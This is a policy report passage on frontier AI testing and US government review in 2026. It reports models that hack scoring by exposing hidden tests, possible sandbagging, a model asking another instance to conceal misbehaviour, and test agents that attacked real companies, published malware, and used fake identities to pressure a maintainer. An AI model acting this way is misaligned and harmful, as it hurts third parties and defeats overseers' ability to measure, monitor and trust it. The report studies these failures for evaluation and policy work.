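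Such counts are a lower bound because a model can recognise a test without writing anything about it, as *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tried to find an upper bound by asking models directly. The team, which included two UK AISI researchers, showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about where a transcript came from, and the transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The researchers calculated how likely each model was to score a random test transcript higher than a random real one. Guessing would give 50%. The 12 models got between 76% and 89%, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

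These figures have weaknesses too. The real transcripts came from public collections, which may not resemble a company's actual traffic. Which model had produced a real transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores, enough to change the ranking of the models. The researchers also could not be sure that the models answered honestly. Still, the figures rose from older to newer models within each family, which is a reason to expect the problem to grow.

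Recognising a test matters for safety only if it changes what a model does. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. The comparison was not controlled, and more obvious hazards may have prompted both the suspicion and the caution. Suspicion did not always lead to caution. In one episode the model wrote that refusing might be correct, guessed that the test "probably wants the pour done", and poured the liquid. Some models may behave worse in a test than in real use because they treat their actions as having no consequences.

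A positive result on a test of ability remains good evidence even if the model recognised the test, because a model cannot fake a completed break-in. A negative result is weaker evidence, because the model might have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Tests for loss of control are the most affected by this problem, since they depend on what a model chooses to do. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a frontier model behaved as intended. The model had remarked on being in a test so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

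Testers have some partial remedies. Li and colleagues recommend that testers publish, alongside each test's results, a measure of how easily models can recognise it as a test. Researchers who can see inside a model can also suppress the internal signals linked to recognising a test and check whether the model's behaviour changes. Outsiders generally cannot do this with closed models, which include most of the models governments care about.

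### One model, three scores

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much can depend on a scoring rule. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, and the model often cheated. Some of its intermediate submissions contained code that exposed METR's hidden tests, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold.

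METR calculated the time horizon under three rules:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon at 50% reliability | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. This is sensible if the purpose is to learn whether the model can do the work, because copying the answer doesn't show that it can. But the rule may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to solve the same tasks honestly. Leaving out the cheating attempts avoids assuming that it couldn't, but also removes all the data on several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

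Counting cheating as success measures a model's ability to pass by any means. That is a poor measure of programming skill, but finding holes in a marking system is close to hacking, so testers interested in cyber attacks shouldn't simply discard the cheating. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

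The choice of scoring rule could have legal consequences. If a law applied to models with a time horizon above 50 hours, METR's point estimates would put GPT-5.6 Sol outside the law under the usual rule and inside it under either of the others, even though the model's behaviour was the same. Such a threshold needs a scoring rule written in advance, and testers should also publish the results under the alternatives, as METR did. METR also suspects that the wording of its instructions affects how often models cheat, so people could still dispute a result under a fixed scoring rule.

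### What people add after the test

Testers examine a model with particular tools and a particular budget, and later users may add to either. Goemans and colleagues, nine of whose eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, use the term "non-model gains" for increases in ability that do not come from improving the underlying model. They describe three sources of these gains that already matter and three that may matter later.

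Inference gain is the improvement a model gets from using more computing power when it runs. The open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2 outperformed Gemini 3, a generally stronger closed model, on several prominent tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Extra computing power therefore narrows the lead that closed models have over open-weight ones. The safeguards and monitoring that developers can put around closed models protect the public only while that lead is large.

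Systems gain comes from tools, scaffolds, elaborate prompts and further training for a narrow purpose. Google's Big Sleep combined a model with a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such system to find a previously unknown software flaw. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-backed group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and used it for espionage. Scaffolds are cheap to build compared with training a frontier model, and once someone publishes the method, anyone can copy it.

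Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer and testers don't have, such as classified data, undisclosed software flaws or specialised military hardware. Government testers can try a model with their own state's secrets but not with another state's. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that the size of these gains is hard to estimate because hardly anyone can measure them.

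Possible future sources of risk are embodiment, continual learning and diffusion. Embodiment means putting a model in control of a robot, where its errors can cause physical accidents. With continual learning, a model's parameters would keep changing as people used it, so test results from January might no longer apply in June. A test of one model cannot reveal the effects of diffusion, which are the combined effects of many AI systems acting at once, such as a chain of failures among automated traders in a financial market.

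Critics can object that the underlying model still determines most of what a system can do. Big Sleep and other impressive systems used models at or near the frontier, so they argue that testing those models remains the most effective way to intervene. Goemans and colleagues answer that cheaper models are also improving, and that more people will be able to do dangerous things with them even if the worst attack still requires the best model. Both points seem right. Testing the strongest models helps a government foresee the most serious attacks, but it is less useful for estimating how many people could carry out a lesser one.

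The paper recommends keeping model tests and adding other measures, including giving some responsibility to companies that build much more capable systems on top of a model. Google DeepMind would benefit from sharing that responsibility, but the examples don't require trusting the company's claims. The advice for testers is to retest a model when somebody discovers a new way to improve it, and to develop tests with national-security agencies that can supply restricted material. Researchers can also try to forecast the gains from such improvements. This looks more promising for computing power, where regular patterns are emerging, than for scaffolds.

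### Use and theft before release

Developers use their models internally before releasing them, so a test tied to release comes after this use has begun. An outsider who tests the finished product may learn little about how the model behaved inside the company. For example, an OpenAI model broke into an Australian government website during training. UK AISI has warned that capable agents in research settings or with privileged access can cause harm, as can people who misuse released models.

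When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI told it about incidents during internal use in which the model had tried to get another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI's monitoring had caught this, and that the model had misbehaved so openly. If monitoring caught much less misbehaviour in later models, METR would have to ask whether they had improved or had learned to evade the monitoring. METR considers the answer "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm", because an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

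Testers can reduce the gap by starting earlier and getting more information. UK AISI already tests some unfinished checkpoints, and METR obtained OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about its risks. Both still depend on what the developer agrees to share.

Theft is a harder problem because someone who copies a model's parameters before release has, in effect, an open-weight model. Officials could learn from a later test what the thief has, but the test could not get it back. The developer therefore needs to know about dangerous abilities while the model is still in training, early enough to protect the parameters.

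### When a test causes a break-in

In cyber tests, models are told to attack a target, often with their safeguards switched off, and in 2026 several models attacked the wrong targets. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which models gained access to real organisations' systems. All three occurred in tests built by Irregular, an outside company. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

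In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, obtaining passwords and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. Its written reasoning shows that it recognised the system as real each time, but this never made it stop.

In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used passwords stolen from that system to reach more of the company's systems. In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

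Anthropic first saw the incidents as closer to operational failures than model failures, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. It later withdrew much of that explanation. In a fuller assessment, it reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, and concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the PyPI attack and added signs that the internet was real. The model usually continued the attack, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

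Anthropic also admitted that its pre-release checks had given it no warning of misbehaviour this serious. It had never run a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that the setting was simulated with signs that it was real. It has since added one, but expects other gaps remain. This is perhaps the episode's best evidence of the limits of testing, because the company had full access to its own models and still missed the problem.

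Other developers had similar trouble with the same contractor, Irregular. Google's Gemini broke into other companies' systems during a test Irregular ran in May 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Broke Into Real Company Systems After Security Test Domain Mix-Up* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models also reached the public internet through a misconfigured Irregular test. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes these incidents to the supply chain for evaluations rather than to independent failures of the models. That convincingly explains how the models got onto the internet, but not what they did there, since one model stopped when it recognised a real target and another did not.

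UK AISI also had an accident, between 25 and 28 July, during 122 runs comparing two cyber ranges. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to pressure its maintainer, who rejected the code. An agent also left messages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with instructions for using its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. UK AISI's investigation found no real-world harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

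Faulty instructions explain part of this behaviour. In some runs, they led the agent to conclude that it could solve the task only by going outside the permitted scope. But agents also broke the rules in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. UK AISI could not determine to what extent the agents mistook the real world for part of the exercise.

General security monitoring detected data leaving the institute through an anonymity network, and staff shut down the runs within an hour. By then, some of the activity was days old. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, warned in Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that detection after the fact would not be enough. UK AISI is adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen, tighter limits on internet access, and checks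 that each task has a permitted solution.

These precautions make the tests less realistic. Real attackers have the internet, so a test without it may underestimate what they could do, and a model may more easily recognise a sealed network as artificial. Testers can recover some realism by allowing access only to selected sites and watching every run. For models that will publish malware to win an exercise, the precautions seem worth the remaining loss of realism.

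### What a finding can justify

A positive finding is often enough to act on. If a model without safeguards completes an attack on a simulated company, the developer has reason to strengthen the safeguards, restrict access to the most dangerous functions and guard the model's parameters more closely. Officials have reason to warn the people who defend similar networks. None of these decisions requires knowing how often the attack would succeed against a real company. Withholding a model altogether requires more evidence, including how much the model adds to what attackers can already get and whether its safeguards hold.

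A negative finding can help justify releasing a model that stays on its developer's servers, where the developer can still act if the testers missed something. It gives much weaker support for publishing the model's parameters, because people can apply any later improvement in technique to the copies already in circulation. It also does not justify ending post-release monitoring.

Tests cannot certify a model as trustworthy. Pistillo and Stix, writing about military use, know of no evaluation that can guarantee a model will behave as intended, though some can detect when it does not. They compare such testing to a background check, in which an investigator looks for reasons to distrust a candidate. They advise trying models first in low-stakes settings with few permissions and unclassified information, expanding their role in stages, and sending any model that behaves worryingly back for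 further testing.

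## What does the US government do with the results now?

The US government has no general rule for what to do when a test shows that a model is dangerous. Executive Order 14409 lets officials learn about such models early if the developer agrees. In June 2026, officials used export law to stop access to two models, and later that month they held back a third model by asking its developer to wait. CAISI's tests appear to have had little influence in either case.

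### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, after postponing a signing planned for May. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, reports that the May draft called on developers to give the government their most capable models up to 90 days before release. EDUCAUSE Review's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that industry representatives argued such a long review would slow product releases. The final version allows 30 days.

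The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. By the same deadline, they had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could submit their models. The departments had to consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, but the order does not name CAISI.

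The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign signals intelligence and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks, decides how much cyber ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director first consults other officials, including the National Cyber Director in the White House and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The wording is less clear about who applies the threshold to a particular model, since developers may engage "the Federal Government" to find out whether their model meets it.

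In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu reads the order as giving the NSA director both jobs, and objects that nobody outside the process could then catch mistakes. This is a reasonable worry even if the NSA is the best-qualified agency. If the director set the threshold too high, dangerous models would escape review, and outsiders could not notice because they would see neither the threshold nor the scores.

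Under the order, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The 30-day period ends when the partners get the model, so the public could wait longer, although press reports often describe it as a period before public release. The order sets no minimum length for the government's early access or for the partners'.

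The results can be useful even if nobody delays a model's release. If officials learn that a model is good at finding a certain kind of flaw, they can look for that flaw in government systems and warn others to do the same. The order also directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate how software vulnerabilities are found and patches are distributed. Another provision is meant to get defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

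Section 3 of the order contains the testing provisions and ends with a clause providing that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limits what officials can do under Section 3 but does not remove their powers under other laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* accordingly describes the order as broadly continuing an approach based on voluntary evaluations and agencies' existing authorities.

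The order sets out no response to an alarming result. If the NSA found that a model could break into a bank without help, officials could examine the model and help choose its first users, but the order would give them no power to delay its release. The benchmarking also covers only cyber ability. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone make a biological virus could fall below the threshold, although CAISI might still test it under its separate agreements.

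### The suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used one of its other powers to direct Anthropic to suspend all access to two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, by any foreign national inside or outside the United States. The directive covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers, including Americans.

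Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the government's concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for the safeguards that limit Fable 5's help with certain cyber tasks, such as finding software flaws. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic described the problem as narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the directive.

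The department acted under the Export Administration Regulations (Dasgupta, 2026, *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive*), which let it require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods or technology abroad. The regulations also cover "deemed exports", in which a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national within the United States, which is why the directive could apply to a foreign Anthropic engineer in California. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls the directive the first major use of export controls directly against AI models rather than chips or other hardware.

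Export law was quick to use but poorly suited to the reported problem. A jailbreak that gets a model to help with cyber attacks is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one, but the directive applied only to foreign nationals. It also barred foreign employees who might have helped repair the safeguards. American criminals lost access only because Anthropic shut the models down for everyone.

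Anthropic called the directive a "misunderstanding". According to Defensemirror.com's *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026), the company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted it to do so through a process set out in statute. Anthropic had a commercial interest in restoring access to its models, although a statutory process could also be used against it.

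On 26 June, Anthropic said the government had allowed it to release Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations. Four days later the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, and Anthropic planned to begin restoring access on 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export the models or to release them to foreign nationals in the United States. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter and reports that the standoff lasted 18 days.

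Lutnick also said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, inform the government of malicious activity, and work with officials on standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models. The terms quoted in the press do not include a test the models had to pass or a particular flaw Anthropic had to fix, so other developers can learn little from them about how to avoid a similar suspension.

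### The delay of GPT-5.6

Before the government lifted the controls on Anthropic, it asked OpenAI to delay the full public launch of GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed and gave the model only to a small group of vetted partners. CNA describes the government's action as a request and does not identify a legal power behind it. The voluntary framework was still unfinished, and the government could not have used section 3 of the order to compel OpenAI to wait.

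Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers". Officials could do either without the other, but the order combines them by providing for both government access and a joint choice of trusted partners.

Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July after working closely with the government. On 21 July, Google said it had also given the government a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before release. By then, the country's three best-known AI developers had all dealt with the government over a new model that summer, but officials had not finished the framework for organising such dealings.

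### Who decided, and what CAISI contributed

The Commerce Department formally made the decision to restrict Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes it as the product of a struggle for influence among people close to the president. They included Susie Wiles, his chief of staff; Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary; David Sacks, his former adviser on AI; and several business leaders. Lutnick appears to have had less influence, even though his department issued the directive. Wiles and Bessent later pressed the department to work with Anthropic to restore access.

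CAISI played only a minor role. Its leader at the time, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities, and his office seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline. Fall also held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. Transformer concludes that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the outcome, and that CAISI played a similarly minor role in the delay and approval of GPT-5.6.

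Lutnick's public account gave more weight to technical work. When he announced the end of the controls, he said officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Forlini likewise reports that the government worked with the company to strengthen security before the models returned. But Lutnick did not credit CAISI in that statement, and "analyze" could mean anything from a new round of testing to a review of Anthropic's own results.

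These accounts are compatible if political advisers decided whether to restrict the models and technical staff helped settle the terms of their return. Transformer's account deserves some weight because it names the officials involved and describes particular meetings, but the article argues for a stronger CAISI and draws partly on unnamed sources. Outsiders also have difficulty measuring a test's influence, since a minister may rely on a briefing without acknowledging it. CAISI's findings might have resolved the question, but the administration had stopped it from publishing its model assessments in June.

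According to Transformer, the companies' safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This suggests that UK AISI's tests had the clearest effect on these products, although CAISI may have found vulnerabilities that the documents omit, because some of its work is classified and companies choose what to include.

### The difference between a finding and a rule

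The US government had findings about Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6, whatever their quality, but no public rule connecting findings to consequences. A finding is a claim about a model, for example that testers got past its safeguards in six hours. A rule would specify which findings count, who must act on them, what that person may do and how the developer can respond.

A rule to address the problem the government reportedly found in Fable 5 would have needed to distinguish serious jailbreaks from trivial ones. UK AISI had found ways past the safeguards of every system it had tested by December 2025, so suspending any model with a known jailbreak would have taken all of those systems off the market. The government might have judged a jailbreak's seriousness by how many kinds of dangerous request it unlocked, how much skill it took and whether it gave attackers help they could not get elsewhere.

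The government would also need to decide how to respond when testers found a jailbreak. For a narrow jailbreak, it might give the developer a week to fix the problem and submit the model for another test. For a universal jailbreak on a model that could attack power stations, it might suspend access immediately. In either case, the developer would need to see enough evidence to fix the fault or dispute the finding. Anthropic complained that it had not received this evidence.

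Rules make it easier to check whether officials treat similar cases alike. Anthropic received a binding directive and shut off two models for all its customers, while OpenAI received a request and kept serving selected partners. Officials may have had good reasons to treat the companies differently. Anthropic's models were already in use when officials learned of the jailbreak, whereas OpenAI had not fully launched its model, and delaying a launch is less disruptive than a shutdown. But without published findings or criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether officials acted on the evidence or on the companies' standing with the White House.

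A rule based on a fixed score would have problems too. The score can depend heavily on how testers treat cheating, as METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol showed, and a new kind of danger may appear that no threshold covers. Officials therefore need some discretion, particularly in an emergency. A law could grant that discretion and still require them to give the developer reasons, set an expiry date for any suspension and allow an appeal.

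### The framework of August 2026

The White House announced on 3 August that the voluntary framework had been finished by its 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials presented the framework to these companies and others, including Meta and Nvidia. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the framework and that the administration did not plan to publish it.

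Most of what the public knows about the framework's content comes from people briefed on the White House meetings, who spoke to Axios. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but does not clearly define either. It limits which employees can use a model during the 30-day review. The model must stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who accesses it. Several administration officials take part in the review, with no single office in charge.

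The order refers to "AI models" in general, and the framework adds the restriction to closed models. According to Axios, the framework also specifies that nothing in it should be taken to restrict open models after their release. This exempts the models for which testing before release matters most, because their release can't be undone. A defender of the exemption could reply that the most capable American models are closed, so reviewing them gives the government the earliest warning of new abilities. But this argument would fail if an American developer published the parameters of a frontier model.

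Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they planned to release. Testing a near-final version makes the results more relevant to the released model, but it doesn't address the risks of internal use and theft before release.

The reported terms cover how the government obtains a model and keeps it secure, both of which matter to companies worried about leaks. They don't specify what happens after a bad result, so if the reports are complete, the framework leaves the hardest question of the summer unresolved. Involving several officials could bring more expertise to a review, but it could also make it harder to establish who is responsible for the decision.

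### Keeping the framework secret

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the administration had not released the framework. OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra by then, so the government was already reviewing a flagship model under terms the public could not read. Officials also did not have to publish the results.

Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's case, including its demand to know the legal authority for the reviews. The two sides reached an agreement in September. The administration nonetheless declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information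 on AI Testing Framework*, and does not appear to have published the framework since.

In its letter of 30 October, the government said it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and claimed that the law exempted all of them from disclosure. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the accompanying index of the records. One is a seven-page document dated 31 July, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Another is a draft executive order from May, which the government identified as the record concerning its legal authority.

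The other 28 records are messages to AI companies, almost all emails, that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. They run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were clearing partners more than a month before they finished the framework. The government said the names came from confidential customer lists it had received. This partly supports Altman's complaint about officials picking customers. Officials seem to have decided who could have early access, but apparently by approving names from lists of existing customers.

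The government's stated reasons for secrecy have also changed. In August a White House official told Axios, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them". In October the government withheld the framework partly under an exemption for classified national-security information, and warned that disclosure could cause "grave damage". Perhaps only part of the document is classified, but the government claimed it could not release any of it. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims in the documents it reviewed.

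### The argument over a voluntary process

Supporters of the voluntary process argue that a long review keeps a useful model from defenders as well as attackers while rivals continue to work. The Decoder reported in the summer that open-weight models had matched the cyber performance frontier models had four months earlier. If a closed model is about four months ahead, a 90-day review would take up roughly three-quarters of its lead and a 30-day review about a quarter. The administration has cited innovation and competition with China as reasons for its approach, according to CBS News, and the order makes "global AI dominance" a goal.

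Another advantage is that the NSA director can revise a threshold when the evidence changes, whereas Congress could take years to amend one written into law. The evidence changed in February 2026, for example, when UK AISI revised its estimate of how fast AI cyber ability was growing. Voluntary cooperation may also give testers better access. Companies have given CAISI and UK AISI models without safeguards, but they might hand over only what the law required if they were compelled.

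Some specialists outside government welcomed the order. Jenny Marron, executive director of the AI policy think tank IAPS, said it strengthened the partnership between government and industry. A colleague saw the classified benchmarks and the process for identifying covered models as important steps towards managing security risks more systematically. Their case can hold even if the current process is insufficient, because officials can hardly write a sensible rule before they have some experience of testing models and dealing with the results.

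There is also a serious argument for secrecy. Publishing the tests could help developers train their models to pass them, and could reveal what the NSA knows about attacking computer networks. Semafor's *View* argues that the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities for attack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway. In this account, nobody should expect the reviews to certify models as safe, because the science does not yet allow it.

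Critics generally accept that some details should remain secret. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that the government could protect sensitive details with targeted restrictions and still publish definitions and criteria. Without published criteria, people may suspect officials of favouritism when they approve a model or of a grudge when they block one. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute adds that the public "can’t scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks". A badly chosen threshold might go unnoticed by anyone outside the process.

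Secrecy also affects competition among developers. Axios' sources expected the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems, and firms that were not at the August meeting did not know the framework's terms. A company about to reach the frontier would struggle to plan for a review that its largest competitors had already helped to shape. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wants the framework published, and that the preview largely excluded open-source developers. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* had earlier noted that companies without a briefing could face a complicated choice about whether to join.

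Protect Democracy goes further and argues that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products, without legislation or oversight from Congress. This overstates the order, because a developer can legally decline to take part. The events of June make the charge more plausible, because a company that refuses a review knows that the Commerce Department has used export controls to stop access to a rival's models. Mondaq similarly suggests that taking part may be close to mandatory in practice, because companies that refuse risk national-security scrutiny and damage to their reputations.

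This pressure weakens the administration's case for the voluntary process. Companies benefit from a voluntary system partly because they can refuse, but they can refuse safely only if they know how the government might respond. Some members of Congress want to make reviews compulsory, and a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November would do so, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The government could remove much of the uncertainty without compulsion by publishing who decides, what kinds of finding might lead to a restriction and how a developer can challenge a restriction, while keeping the tests and the exact threshold secret.

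## Should release depend on a government test?

A law could tie a model's release to a government test by requiring the developer to submit the model, wait for the results, or satisfy the testers. The current American process requires none of these. OpenAI, Anthropic and several members of Congress have proposed going further, and their proposals differ most over what should happen when a test goes badly or the testers don't finish in time. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed any of the bills.

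### OpenAI's compulsory test without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law published on 2 June, would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would examine what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains in the product as deployed. It could recommend changes, but the developer would still decide whether to release the model. The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and explain how it had responded.

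The law would set a deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed the deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. The blueprint leaves Congress to choose the deadline and the threshold for coverage. It would also postpone the requirement until CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, but it doesn't specify who would decide when CAISI was ready.

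Developers would still have some reason to cooperate. OpenAI also wants federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that have not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. A developer that released a model because CAISI ran out of time would presumably still want the evaluation finished, so that it could sell the model to the government.

Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, reviews the blueprint provision by provision in a commentary also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan 2026). She concludes that an evaluator who can't withhold permission is in practice a well-funded government red team with a disclosure requirement. She thinks disclosure before release and liability afterwards would be workable for most harms. They are weakest against catastrophes, because a court can award damages after a biological attack but can't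 undo it.

### Anthropic's options for blocking a model

Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would also have to engage an independent evaluator regularly, starting within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would have access to their most capable models and unredacted risk reports, and could question their staff.

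Under one set of options, a government agency could act in four situations:

- The developer had not completed or published a required report or evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the model's safeguards.

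The agency could then seek fines or a ban on releasing more models until the developer fixed the problem. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on a model already in use.

Anthropic also lists ways to prevent abuse of this power. Congress could require the agency to go to court for any remedy, while letting it take temporary measures against imminent dangers that would lapse unless a judge upheld them. Congress could also let the agency act only in the four situations above, and not on its own view of the risk. Under this second limit, though, the agency would have no grounds to act if an evaluator without a security clearance had found nothing wrong with a model, even if intelligence officers knew that the model would solve the exact problem holding up a hostile group's weapon.

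In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes the proposal in stronger terms. He wants frontier models to go through mandatory testing, as aircraft do, and the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that falls short. The framework itself requires regular independent evaluation but does not make each release wait for one. A developer would publish its own test results with a new model, but the evaluator might not review them until the next risk report, which could be up to six months away.

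### The American AI Security Act

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler introduced on 10 November, is the bill that comes closest to requiring government approval. According to MeriTalk, before releasing a covered model or a substantially modified version of it, developers would have to give the NSA access to the model, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

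New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that the review would last 30 days and that the government could extend it once, by another 30. Release would generally depend on the developer carrying out the NSA's recommendations. But as in OpenAI's blueprint, the developer could release the model if the government missed the deadline. The NSA would therefore have strong power to hold back a model, but only if it finished its review within 60 days. The bill is before the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees.

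An older Senate bill would require developers to submit their models for testing, but apparently not to pass. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal for compulsory testing in the Department of Energy. The bill's text, as reproduced by Congress.wiki, bans deployment by anyone who does not comply and sets a fine of at least $1 million a day. But the condition for release appears to be taking part and handing over the required information, so a developer could meet it even if every test found alarming capabilities.

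### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

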